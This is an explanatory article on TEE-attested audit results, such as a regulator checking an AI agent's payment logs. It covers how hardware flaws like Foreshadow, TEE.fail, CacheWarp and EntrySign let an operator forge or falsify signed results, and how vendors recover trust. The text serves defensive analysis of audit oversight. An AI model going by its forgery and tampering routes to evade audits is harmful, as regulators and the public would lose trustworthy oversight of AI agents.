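# Attested audit results after a flaw is found in the secure hardware that signed them

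## What is an attested audit result, and what does it claim?

An attested audit result is the outcome of an audit that ran inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), together with a statement signed by the processor that identifies the program that produced it. A TEE is a processor mode that isolates a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. It can be an enclave, which isolates a single program, as in Intel's SGX, or a confidential virtual machine, which isolates an entire virtual machine with its own operating system, as in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Cloud customers mostly use TEEs to keep the cloud company from reading their data. Auditors can use them to analyze material that its owner will not hand over, and the signature gives outsiders a reason to believe the result.

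That reason depends on the processor being secure. Researchers regularly disclose flaws in this kind of hardware, and each disclosure casts doubt on results that the affected machines signed earlier. The amount of doubt depends on what the signature covers, as the following example shows.

### A private log and a signed answer

Suppose a company develops an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a mail account or a payment system. A regulator wants to know whether the agent made any payment in March without a human's approval. The agent's logs contain the answer, but the developer has good reason to refuse to hand over a copy. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a complete log may contain the full task, the model's intermediate reasoning and personal data that the agent retrieved, which makes it a high-value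 target for thieves.

The regulator appoints an auditor, who writes and publishes a query program. The developer starts a confidential virtual machine that contains the program and gives it the March logs. The program counts the unapproved payments, finds none, and requests an attestation report from the processor, which is the signed statement mentioned above (Intel calls it a quote). The developer sends the answer and the report to the regulator and keeps the logs. The regulator is the relying party, the one who will make a decision based on the report.

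The closest published design is in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026). Its auditing program is a language model agent that reads the private files through a narrow interface and may answer outside questions only with true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a cap of 40 questions limits the leak to about 80 bits per session, far too little to reconstruct a codebase or a 256-bit key. Rowstron tried the system on 21 published research codebases, asking among other things whether the code implemented the system in the accompanying paper. The verdict on that question was "no" every time a codebase was paired with a randomly chosen wrong paper. Rowstron emulated the TEE because the test machine had no suitable one, so the experiment tested the auditing but not the hardware protection.

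### What the signature covers

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's chips produce a report. While the virtual machine loads, a separate security processor on the chip computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic digest of the machine's initial contents. For each page, it hashes the previous digest together with the new page's own digest, address, type and permissions, so changing one byte or the loading order changes the final value. Later, the running program requests a report and supplies 64 bytes of its choice. The security processor puts these bytes in a field named REPORT_DATA, adds the measurement and the platform's version numbers, and signs the roughly one-kilobyte report with the attestation key.

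Sixty-four bytes will not hold an audit's findings, but they will hold a digest of them. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, gives a notation for this. Let S be the private input, h_S its digest, Conf the public configuration of the audit, and Verdict the outcome. With H for the hash function and AR(x) for an attestation report that carries x in REPORT_DATA, the result is

`R = AR( H( h_S, Conf, Verdict ) )`

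Imamura's full version also includes digests of the build configuration and of any private auxiliary input, such as a formal proof. These apply to audits of source code but not of a log file. The developer publishes h_S, Conf, Verdict and R, but not S. If anyone later changes the count from 0 to 3, or March to April, the digest will no longer match the signed one.

A verifier checks the key behind the signature by tracing it to AMD's root key. AMD fuses secret values into each chip at manufacture, and the chip derives its attestation key from those secrets and its current firmware versions. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for that chip at those versions. The version numbers describe the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. When a vendor ships a security fix, it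 raises the security version number of the repaired component, so a verifier can tell patched machines from unpatched ones. Besides the report, the regulator needs the verification collateral, which is vendor-signed data consisting of the certificates, the list of revoked certificates and the table of acceptable versions.

| Part of the report | In the example | What the regulator compares it with |
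|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Digest of the virtual machine holding the query program | A digest computed from the published program |
| REPORT_DATA | H(h_S, Conf, Verdict) | The same digest, recomputed from the published values |
| Version numbers | Firmware and microcode on the developer's machine | The lowest versions the regulator accepts |
| Signature | Made with the chip's attestation key | The certificate chain and the revocation list |

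### Four claims behind one answer

Even if every comparison succeeds, that alone does not establish that "the agent made no unapproved payments in March." A reader who accepts that statement accepts four separate claims: that genuine hardware signed the report, that a known program ran, that nobody tampered with the run, and that the input was honest.

The certificates show that AMD endorsed a particular attestation key, but not where that key was when the report was signed. As Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, anyone who has the key, or can certify one, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. The claim that a report came from genuine hardware therefore depends on the assumption that the key never left that hardware.

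The regulator can use a measurement to identify which program ran only if she can connect the digest to something readable. Imamura requires either that the auditor's program be open source and reproducibly buildable, so that anyone who compiles it gets identical bytes, or that its binary be public. Even then, the program may miscount, since a digest identifies code but doesn't show that it is correct. The measurement may also cover too little. AMD's launch measurement typically covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line, but not what the machine loads after booting. If the query is on a disk that the machine mounts later, the measurement identifies the container but not the query. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, citing Trail of Bits' security audit of WhatsApp's TEE design. Imamura's notation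 closes the gap for the query itself, because the signature covers Conf.

The measurement is taken at launch, and the isolation must then hold against the machine's operator until the result is signed. In the example, the operator may well be the developer, who would like the count to be zero. A confidential virtual machine also contains a good deal that could alter the count. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) notes that the isolation boundary encloses the entire virtual machine, so separating operations this way would take one machine per operation. It also cites attacks that change which of several models handles a request without changing the models or the code.

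The hardware does not establish whether the logs are complete or true. The digest h_S identifies the file the program read, which helps only if somebody can match h_S to the real logs. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), this is easy because the funding agency holds the original application and can compare digests. An agent's developer is usually the only one with the logs, so their digests have to be recorded before the audit, for instance through an append-only log whose digests go to a public ledger while the agent works. Rowstron's design fixes the digest of every file before the first question and aborts if a file changes afterwards. This prevents substitutions during the audit but not tampering before it.

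Imamura cautions that a developer can run many audits and show only the favorable ones, so a verdict means only that this audit, under this configuration, gave this outcome. In an audit of logs, the developer could vary the period or the definition of "approval" until the result was zero. The regulator can prevent this by prescribing the configuration in advance.

A hardware flaw weakens the claims about the hardware, the program and the run. It doesn't affect the evidence that the input was honest, because that evidence comes from outside the chip.

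### Three designs for results that outlast the computation

In most uses of attestation, two parties check each other before continuing their work. Three recent designs aim instead to produce results that strangers can verify after the computation has ended. The designs make different assumptions about hardware flaws.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run safety benchmarks on AI models when the model's provider and the auditor distrust each other and neither wants to give up its files. A TEE starts from a public image, generates a key pair, and attests to both the image and the public key. Both parties check this attestation, then the provider uploads its encrypted model and the auditor uploads its encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, publishes a single aggregate score with an attestation to a public transparency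 log, and shuts down. An optional step before the audit compresses the model and attests that the compressed version came from the original. Later, users receive attestations linking the replies they get to the audited model and its score.

In the paper's text, the attestation binds the model and the audit to the score. The published pseudocode, which omits some details, passes only the digests of the model and the audit to the attestation call and releases the score alongside the attestation. A real implementation would also have to include the score in the signed data, as Imamura does, or anyone relaying the result could change the score.

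The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model compressed to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 51.4 percent, against 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave version ran at 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on the GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, which Schnabl and colleagues put at 21.7 times the cost of the GPU. The enclave roughly doubled that cost because it required renting a larger machine, although it ran only about 10 percent slower than an unprotected machine with the same number of processor cores. With GPUs that support confidential computing, the team expects an overhead as small as fivefold.

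Their threat model includes an attacker with physical access, whom they rely on isolation and memory encryption to stop. That is optimistic, given the practical memory-bus attacks on current designs that Asad and colleagues list. As a hedge, they let the parties run the audit on several makes of TEE and decide later which attestation to trust. This protects the integrity of the score but weakens secrecy, since one broken TEE is enough to leak the model.

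Imamura's protocol certifies properties of proprietary software. One TEE program compiles the secret source code and attests which binary came out, and another audits the same source and attests the verdict. By matching the digests, a customer can confirm that the running binary came from source that passed the audit, without seeing the source or the binary. The prototype covers only the audit half. Inside an SGX enclave, it runs Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems, and puts a digest of the findings and the script's own digest into the report. Imamura treats the chip vendor's root of trust as sound and excludes physical and side-channel attacks (those that infer secrets from timing or other indirect traces) from the protocol's analysis. He concedes that cheap physical attacks weaken this assumption, and advises that a third party with no stake in the verdict host the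 machine, preferably a cloud provider. If the vendor later revokes the platform version, the developer has to rerun the audit.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a more general service, built at Nokia Bell Labs, that certifies datasets, models and software. An SGX enclave acts as the controller and sends the work to a confidential virtual machine with a GPU. Counting licenses and comment languages in a 6-gigabyte collection of code took almost three hours and produced a 19-kilobyte certificate. Certificates can also record facts about the computation, such as the country where it ran and the energy it used. Nobody can recover these facts by running the job again, so a certificate that records them is hard to replace once it is no longer credible.

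CACTEE also differs in what the hardware signs. At startup the controller generates a key pair and puts a digest of the public key in its quote. It then signs each certificate with the private key, so the hardware's signature covers the result only indirectly, through this key pair. An attacker who read the private key out of the enclave's memory could sign any result under a genuine quote without needing the attestation key. Akkus and Rimac exclude this attack by assuming that the TEE's guarantees are intact and its software is up to date, and by placing physical and side-channel attacks out of scope.

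### Why this is not a mathematical proof

Zero-knowledge proofs are an older cryptographic tool for the regulator's problem. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data, a property called zero knowledge. It must also be sound, which means that no one can forge a proof without knowing secret data that satisfy the statement. In *Confidential Computing Proofs* (2024), Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues compare attestation reports with these proofs and judge both by the same two properties. One of their examples closely resembles the running example. The database is private, while its digest, a query and the query's result are public, and the statement to be proved is that the database has this digest and gives this result for the query.

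Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation reports can both deliver this, but they differ in why a forgery should fail. An attacker with limited computing power has a negligible chance of forging a zero-knowledge proof, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. An attestation report is an ordinary signature on a description of the program and its message, and contains no trace of the computation itself. Its soundness depends on the hardware, including its design, manufacture, supply chain and operation. Russinovich and colleagues give an example with no attacker, in which a cosmic ray flips a bit during the computation. If nothing detects the error, the TEE may sign a false statement, whereas a zero-knowledge prover would produce a proof that fails to verify.

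The hardware route is attractive because it adds little computing time. Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead of recent TEEs below 10 percent, while producing a zero-knowledge proof takes several orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself. Verification is fast either way: a laptop verified a compressed AMD report of about 640 bytes in 13 milliseconds, and a 9-kilobyte proof from Nova, a zero-knowledge system for large computations, in about 100 milliseconds. Zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for now for an audit that runs a language model over months of logs, and Imamura concludes the same for software builds and AI code audits. They also would not show whether the logs were genuine, since they too start from a digest that somebody has to authenticate.

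An auditor who chooses a TEE accepts that a result can turn out to be unsound for reasons unrelated to its contents. Verifiers can reduce the risk by requiring current firmware, or by accepting only chips they know are in a trusted data center.

### A check at the door and a record in the file

Engineers designed attestation mainly for decisions that take effect at once. The standard vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document. Its use cases are decisions of this kind, such as a network switch admitting a device, a bank's server agreeing to a transaction, or a manufacturer releasing the key to a machine learning model. The report must be recent in such cases. The verifier typically sends a random number, which the attesting machine includes in the report, so that an old report cannot pass for a new one. *Mission-Aware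 Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) observes that this architecture leaves it to policy how recent the report must be. If a flaw is found, the verifier tightens the policy, and the next connection from an unpatched machine fails.

For an audit result, however, Imamura leaves out the random number, because the report concerns a finished computation and the developer will show it to many readers. Schnabl and colleagues imagine the operator of a self-driving car presenting an audit result in court after an accident, to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. By then certificates may have expired, the revocation list may have grown, and the vendor may no longer accept the firmware version that was current when the audit ran.

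A signed file can stop passing validation even if nobody changes it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) documents this in a pilot of C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files, at the office of Arizona's Secretary of State. An image from the pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, partly because of expired certificates. Such failures matter for election offices because American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

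A record also needs a date, and Asad and colleagues list none among the fields of an AMD report. The grant evaluation design adds one from outside the report by putting the attested bundle in an append-only log and requiring a trusted authority's timestamp that predates any dispute. Without such a date, a reader who learns of a flaw can't reliably tell whether the signature was made before or after forgery first became possible.

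## What can someone do to an audit result once the hardware is broken?

Attacks on secure hardware affect an audit result in different ways. Some let the machine's operator read protected data. Others give the operator the attestation key, which can be used to sign results that no audit produced. Still others let the operator change a computation while it runs, or load firmware that the chip maker never approved. In the March payments example, an attack that only reads data exposes the logs but does not make the count of zero less reliable. With any of the other attacks, the operator can produce a false count that carries a valid signature.

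Most published attacks require control of the software that manages the machine, and some also require physical access. A developer who runs the audit on its own server has both, but one who rents a machine from a cloud company would normally need help from someone who works there.

### Reading the protected data

The harm from reading the logs depends on who reads them. In the running example, the developer operates the machine and owns the logs, so it would learn nothing new. If a cloud company hosts the audit, one of its administrators could read logs that the developer refused to show even to the regulator. Rowstron's cap of about 80 bits per session would not help, because it limits what the auditing program's answers reveal, not what an administrator can find in memory.

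Intel disclosed several flaws of this kind in February 2026. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel's help. The review covered the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines, and found four ways to leak parts of the module's own memory, one of which exposed up to 8 kilobytes. In advisory INTEL-SA-01397, Intel (2026) rated the effect of all four on integrity as "none". The advisory also covers a much worse flaw, which let a host alter a virtual machine.

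Leaked data can still spoil a later audit. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor hides the test questions from the model's provider. A provider who read them during one audit could train its next model on them. The first audit's score would remain correct, but the next model's score would not reliably reflect its abilities.

### How reading turns into signing

An attacker who can read protected memory can forge quotes if that memory holds the attestation key. This is a practical danger on Intel's chips because Intel's own enclaves sign the quotes. A quoting enclave holds the attestation key and signs with it. Another enclave holds the provisioning certification key, which certifies the attestation key and is itself certified by Intel. SGX and TDX both depend on this certification key, so the memory protection that hides a customer's logs also hides the keys used to sign and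 certify every quote. AMD keeps its attestation key in a separate security processor, so an attacker who can read only a virtual machine's memory can't read the key.

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) extracted attestation keys from Intel's enclaves using software alone. It exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it will need them. The attack assumed nothing about the code in the victim enclave and did not always need control of the operating system's kernel. The extracted keys affected millions of devices because Intel's scheme at the time used group signatures, which show only that some member of a large group of processors signed. In 2020, Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues used another software attack, SGAxe, to extract attestation keys from the quoting enclave. They could then sign false quotes that passed as genuine.

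In the autumn of 2025, researchers obtained the keys by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot and recording the encrypted traffic. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the WireTap attack on SGX servers with DDR4 memory required less than $1,000 of equipment and took under 45 minutes. It yielded a signing key, and quotes forged with that key passed Intel's standard verification software. The WireTap team used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that hides its users' data in enclaves, and received the secret seed that the network shares among its trusted members.

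WireTap affected 3rd-generation Xeon processors. According to Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), the follow-up attack of the same name also affects the 4th and 5th generations and Xeon 6, which use the newer DDR5 memory. In their paper *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report building their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted the provisioning certification key of a server with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", by observing a single signing operation. They used that key to certify their own attestation key, which let them sign arbitrary SGX and TDX reports on any computer. According to the Ritual essay, they also forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as UpToDate.

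The Ritual essay puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while an Ars Technica article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, puts it at three. In either case, a brief visit to the machine could be enough. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. A developer with a server in its own building has both physical access and control of the kernel. Intel and AMD both treat this kind of physical attack as out of scope, so in a guarded data center, the building's security has to keep the attacker away from the memory slots.

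### Borrowed reports and other people's keys

An audit that runs a large language model usually needs a GPU, so the relying party also needs evidence that the GPU was protected. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a GPU in a different computer. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that Nvidia's reports aren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker who has already forged the processor's report can present a genuine GPU report from elsewhere. The team tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software under TDX, and one of them was a front end for a language model. Both passed the checks while running without any TEE protection. An operator who did this in an audit could read and change the model, the questions and the answers.

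An attacker may not need the attestation key. Chuang and colleagues also took a secret key directly from Secret's enclave, without attacking Intel's signing enclaves. They recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors had ciphertext hiding, which AMD had added to stop earlier attacks in which the host studied encrypted memory. Ciphertext hiding keeps the encrypted data from the host's software but not from a device on the memory bus.

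CACTEE's controller also sits in an SGX enclave, and its signing key would be a similar target. Imamura's design has no such intermediate key.

### What the holder of a key can forge

Suppose the developer in the running example has extracted such a key from an up-to-date server. Without running the query, the developer can copy the measurement from the auditor's published program, set the verdict to zero, compute H(h_S, Conf, Verdict), and sign with the key. The regulator will find that the measurement, the digest, the version numbers and the certificates all match what she expects.

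Recording the digest of the logs in advance does not prevent a developer from reporting a false count. The developer has the real logs and can place their true digest, h_S, next to that count. The digest is still sound evidence of what the input was, but there is no longer reliable evidence that the count was computed from it.

The developer can also choose the date on a result. Someone who steals a key in December can sign a result dated March, unless the regulator requires an independent timestamp.

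Each of these keys belongs to one chip, which limits the damage. Someone with the key from a second-hand server cannot sign as a processor in a guarded data center. This protects the regulator only if she checks which chip signed. If she accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can break one anywhere and use it to forge an audit that supposedly ran somewhere else. Foreshadow was worse in this respect, because a group signature does not identify the individual chip.

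### Changing the computation while it runs

An attacker can also interfere with the audit without compromising the keys. The genuine chip then signs the correct measurement, but the audit result is wrong.

*CacheWarp*, by Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP and its predecessor SEV-ES. A malicious hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, can undo recent changes to a virtual machine's memory so that the machine continues with old values. The attack needs no special device and doesn't depend on which software the virtual machine runs. Innovations Report's article *CacheWarp* quotes the researchers' example of a program that returns 0 if a user is an administrator and another value if not. The attacker resets the returned value to its initial 0, so the system treats the user as an administrator.

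The March query would be exposed to the same kind of error, since its count of unapproved payments also starts at zero. If the host undid each increase to the count, the program would return zero and the processor would sign that result. Checking the source code would not reveal the problem, because the code would be correct.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists a newer, related flaw, StackWarp, which lets an attacker corrupt data in a virtual machine or make its program jump to different instructions. AMD has issued updates with higher security version numbers for both flaws.

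Battering RAM uses a hardware device to tamper with memory traffic, which WireTap and TEE.fail only observe. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device costs $50, behaves normally while the machine starts and passes its checks, and later redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. The attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. On SGX, the researchers could read and write enclave memory in plaintext and also extracted the platform's provisioning key, so the same device permits both tampering and forgery. On fully updated AMD systems, they bypassed attestation.

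### The wrong program under the right measurement

Some flaws let the host change what the hardware records about a virtual machine. *Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel on Intel® TDX1.5* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) reports one in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. The host could start a malicious virtual machine, replace its recorded measurements with those of a legitimate one, and obtain a genuine signature on the false record. In an audit, the report could then name the published query program even though a different program had run.

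The attack has a similar effect to stealing a key, but it works only on a machine that still runs the vulnerable module. Once Intel's fix, version 1.5.05, is installed and the regulator requires it, the attack no longer produces acceptable reports, whereas a stolen key remains usable until verifiers stop accepting it.

The worst flaw in INTEL-SA-01397, CVE-2025-30513, also came from live migration. Intel rated its severity 8.4 out of 10. It affected TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. An attacker who controlled the host could make a protected virtual machine debuggable, giving the host complete access to its memory. Swidowski and colleagues confirmed the flaw with a working demonstration and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it against Google's customers.

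This flaw is awkward for audits because, as SecurityWeek reported from Google's account, a migration can happen at any point in a virtual machine's life. The owner could check a valid report, hand over the logs, and then lose control of the machine. A report requested at the start of an audit would have been accurate when the chip signed it, but it would not show what happened afterwards.

Waiting to request the report until the answer is ready helps but may not be enough. A TDX report includes the debug setting, so a report from the altered machine itself should show the change. However, Swidowski and colleagues note that the attacker could use the decrypted contents to build another virtual machine, which need not be debuggable.

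The attack works only on virtual machines whose owners allowed migration, and the report also records whether they did. A regulator with an old TDX result can check that attribute. If migration was off, this flaw should not have affected the audit. She also has to check the module's version, because before version 1.5.05 the flaw that Hania and colleagues found let a host switch the migration attribute to "off" in a forged record.

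### More cases from 2026

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* record further flaws of this type. Two from April 2026 describe flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP. One let a malicious hypervisor cause writes into a virtual machine's memory. The other let it change firmware settings and the routing of memory accesses, which compromised secrecy and integrity. In August, Google Cloud listed several TDX flaws that could let a privileged attacker bypass attestation checks, reach restricted registers or decrypt protected memory. Google applied all these fixes to its own servers.

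Intel (2026) described some of the August flaws in advisory INTEL-SA-01436. The most serious, an authentication error, could let a privileged attacker read and alter protected data, though Intel rated the attack as highly complex. Intel employees found the flaw.

A regulator can infer little about a machine's security from a current patch. On most of the affected processors, Intel fixed the February flaws in module version 1.5.24 or 1.5.25. The flaws in the August advisory affect version 1.5.28 and everything earlier, so a regulator who accepted only repaired machines in March was accepting machines with serious flaws that Intel had not yet disclosed.

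### Loading unauthorized firmware

A processor should run only firmware that its manufacturer has approved. An attacker who bypasses that check controls code that the TEE's protections depend on.

CVE-2024-56161, also called EntrySign, is a flaw of this kind in AMD's processors. It concerns microcode, the updatable code that governs how a processor carries out its instructions. Shen and Qin trace the flaw to weak cryptography in the update mechanism, which let an attacker load arbitrary microcode. The attacker needed administrator access to the physical machine's software but did not have to open its case. Google researchers found the flaw, and Google Cloud warned in February 2025 that it compromised both the secrecy and the integrity of SEV-SNP virtual machines. Google had no evidence of exploitation. The Google Cloud bulletin lists the minimum versions that contain the fix, including microcode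 version 219, which customers can look up in their attestation reports.

That check works only if a vulnerable machine cannot sign as a repaired one. AMD ensures this by deriving the attestation key from a secret root seed through repeated hashing. In simplified form, for one firmware component with versions from 0 to 255, the derivation is

`s(255) = root seed,   s(v − 1) = H(s(v))`

Firmware at version v receives secrets derived from s(v). Version 10 can compute version 9's secrets by hashing, but version 9 can't compute version 10's because reversing the hash is infeasible. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore can't pretend to have installed the latest fix. However, the same design makes old audit results less trustworthy, because an attacker who obtains the secrets at version 10 can also sign as versions 0 to 9.

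Shen and Qin defeated this scheme on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They used an old firmware flaw to run their own code on the security processor, then exploited missing write protection on the chip's fuses to extract the root seed. They needed control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, but no physical tampering. An attacker with the root seed can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released, so a regulator's insistence on the newest version does not protect against this attacker.

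AMD briefly acknowledged the underlying firmware flaw in 2021, without technical details. Shen and Qin reported a working exploit in January 2026. According to Asad and colleagues, the attack's initial entry point has since been patched. However, AMD set the seed at manufacture and a firmware update cannot replace it, so anyone who extracted it before the patch can still use it. The first reported effect of a firmware flaw may understate the damage, since in this case unauthorized firmware led to forged signatures.

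### How far back the doubt reaches

The exposure window is the time during which someone could have exploited a flaw on a given machine. It runs from the machine's first use until someone repairs it or revokes its keys, and it usually opens long before researchers publish the flaw. Tampering can falsify a result only if it happens while the audit is running, so an attacker who first learns of the flaw from a later publication can't tamper with that audit.

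An attacker who reads about the flaw years after the audit can still extract a key and sign a result that appears to date from before the disclosure. This doesn't make genuine results from the same chip false, but nobody can tell them from forgeries by their signatures anymore.

| Type of break | Cases | Effect on earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Reading protected data, without a signing key | The four memory leaks in INTEL-SA-01397 | The answers stand. Logs, models or test questions may have leaked. |
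| Obtaining the attestation key, or a key that can certify one | Foreshadow, SGAxe, WireTap, TEE.fail on Intel, Battering RAM on SGX | Any result under the affected key could be a forgery, whatever program or date it names. Independent evidence of when the result existed can limit the doubt. |
| Altering a computation or its recorded measurement | CacheWarp, Battering RAM, CVE-2025-30513, CVE-2023-47855 (the false-measurement flaw in TDX) | A result is wrong only if someone exploited the flaw during that audit. The signature gives no sign of it. |
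| Loading unauthorized firmware | CVE-2024-56161, the attack on EPYC Milan | Results from the exposure window may be wrong. If the attacker also obtained the root seed, forged results can carry any version number and any date. |

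## How do chip makers restore trust after a flaw is disclosed?

An update can fix most flaws in a TEE, but outsiders also need to know which machines have installed it. They can't take the operator's word for this, because they may want protection from the operator. Chip makers therefore tie each security update to new signing keys, which an unrepaired machine cannot derive, and tell verifiers which versions contain the fix. Intel calls this process TCB recovery.

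### Shipping the fix

A fix for a TDX server can come as microcode, a new BIOS (the startup firmware stored on the motherboard) or a new version of the TDX module, and its form determines who has to act. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the repair that each flaw requires on each chip. An operator can replace the TDX module without a restart if the hypervisor supports this, and some microcode also loads while the machine is running. For other microcode, the repair counts as complete only when the BIOS loads it at startup, so the operator has to wait for the server's manufacturer to build a new BIOS, then install it and reboot.

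On servers with 4th-generation Xeon processors, fixing the flaws that Intel disclosed in August 2025 required a new BIOS and version 1.5.16 of the TDX module. Fixing those disclosed in February 2026, which included the migration flaw CVE-2025-30513, required only version 1.5.24 of the module.

Intel raises the security version number (SVN) with each security fix, which also helps prevent a return to the old version. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, the Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel says that a processor compares the SVN of new microcode with the current one and rejects the microcode if its SVN is lower.

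When microcode loads at runtime, some SGX enclaves may have started under the old version. Intel (2021) explains in a white paper that SGX attestation reflects the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine started. To raise the reported microcode version number without a reboot, the operator has to shut down every enclave, clear the memory reserved for them and execute a special instruction. This helps an auditor, because an enclave that started before the update can't produce a report with the new number.

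### New keys for new versions

Like AMD, Intel makes a machine's keys depend on its SVNs. *TEE* (Anati, 2016), a set of Intel slides on SGX, describes how this works. The processor derives its provisioning key from a root key in the hardware, using a one-way function that depends on the firmware's SVN. When the SVN rises, the processor derives a different key, which the older firmware cannot compute. Repaired machines can still derive the older keys that encrypt stored data, so that updates don't make their files unreadable.

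The new key needs a new certificate. If the update changed components in the BIOS, the operator first has to register the machine with Intel again, or Intel's certification service will return an error. Intel signs the certificate, which lists the key's SVNs, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the machine for those numbers.

Someone who stole a key before the update cannot sign as a repaired machine. The protection fails if the attacker also has the root key, or if the update doesn't close the leak. TEE.fail took its key from a fully updated server, and Intel responded by adding certificates to its revocation lists.

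### Comparing a report with Intel's table

For each processor model, Intel signs a table of TCB levels. According to Intel's documentation, each level combines 16 SVNs for SGX components, one for the enclave that certifies attestation keys, and 16 for TDX. Each level also has a status and a date. Intel certifies that the level is free of every flaw in the advisories it had published by that date.

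The table lists levels from highest to lowest. A verifier reads down to the first level where each of the machine's SVNs is at least as high as the one listed, and gives the machine that level's status. The invented table below has only three components.

| Level | Microcode | BIOS component | TDX module | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 6 | UpToDate |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5 | OutOfDate |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 | OutOfDate |

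Suppose the developer's server has the versions (8, 3, 6). The verifier makes two comparisons:

`A: 8 ≥ 7, but 3 < 4, so the server does not reach this level`

`B: 8 ≥ 7, 3 ≥ 3 and 6 ≥ 5, so the server reaches this level`

The server's status is OutOfDate because its BIOS component is older than level A requires, even though its microcode is newer than required. After a BIOS update, the versions are (8, 4, 6) and the status becomes UpToDate.

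Real TDX checks are slightly more complicated. In verifier code from Fortanix, a company that sells software for TEEs, the comparison skips the first two TDX positions on newer machines. It does so because Intel keeps a separate list with a status for each module version from 1.5 onward. A machine needs a good status from both the main table and this list.

Intel's *Platform TCB* defines six possible results for the machine as a whole:

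| Status | Meaning | What the regulator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has the latest updates, and no known advisory applies | Which table the verifier used |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The machine has the updates, but the protected program also needs a workaround | Whether the query program contains the workaround |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The machine has the updates, but a hardware setting leaves a flaw open | Whether that flaw could affect the audit |
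| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the previous conditions apply | Both of the previous points |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks at least one update | Which flaws remain |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The machine lacks an update and has an unsafe setting | Which flaws remain, and what the setting adds |

A fully patched machine can therefore still get a status other than UpToDate. One common cause is hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core. For several advisories, Intel returns ConfigurationNeeded if the operator leaves it on. Intel also states that its data cannot show whether an enclave contains the workarounds that SWHardeningNeeded calls for. In the March example, the regulator could find out by reading the auditor's published source code. If a program's source is secret, she would have to take the developer's word.

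### Two valid tables, twelve months apart

Intel numbers its recoveries and records the number in each table's tcbEvaluationDataNumber field. Several tables are valid at the same time. When Intel discloses a set of flaws, it normally publishes a new table the same day, which verifiers can get by requesting the "early" version. Twelve months later, that table becomes the "standard" version, which verifiers also receive if they don't specify a version. By default, then, an unrepaired machine's status changes only a year after Intel discloses the flaw.

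In the invented example, the standard table would not yet include level A, and level B would be at the top with the status UpToDate. The server with versions (8, 3, 6) would be out of date according to the early table and up to date according to the standard one. Both tables would have valid Intel signatures.

These are the dates for the three most recent recoveries on Intel's list as of June 2026:

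| Recovery | Early table | Standard table | Main server processors affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 | 3rd-generation Xeon (SGX only), Xeon 6 with E-cores | Microcode on the older chips, a new BIOS on Xeon 6 |
| 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, most Xeon 6 | A new BIOS and a new TDX module |
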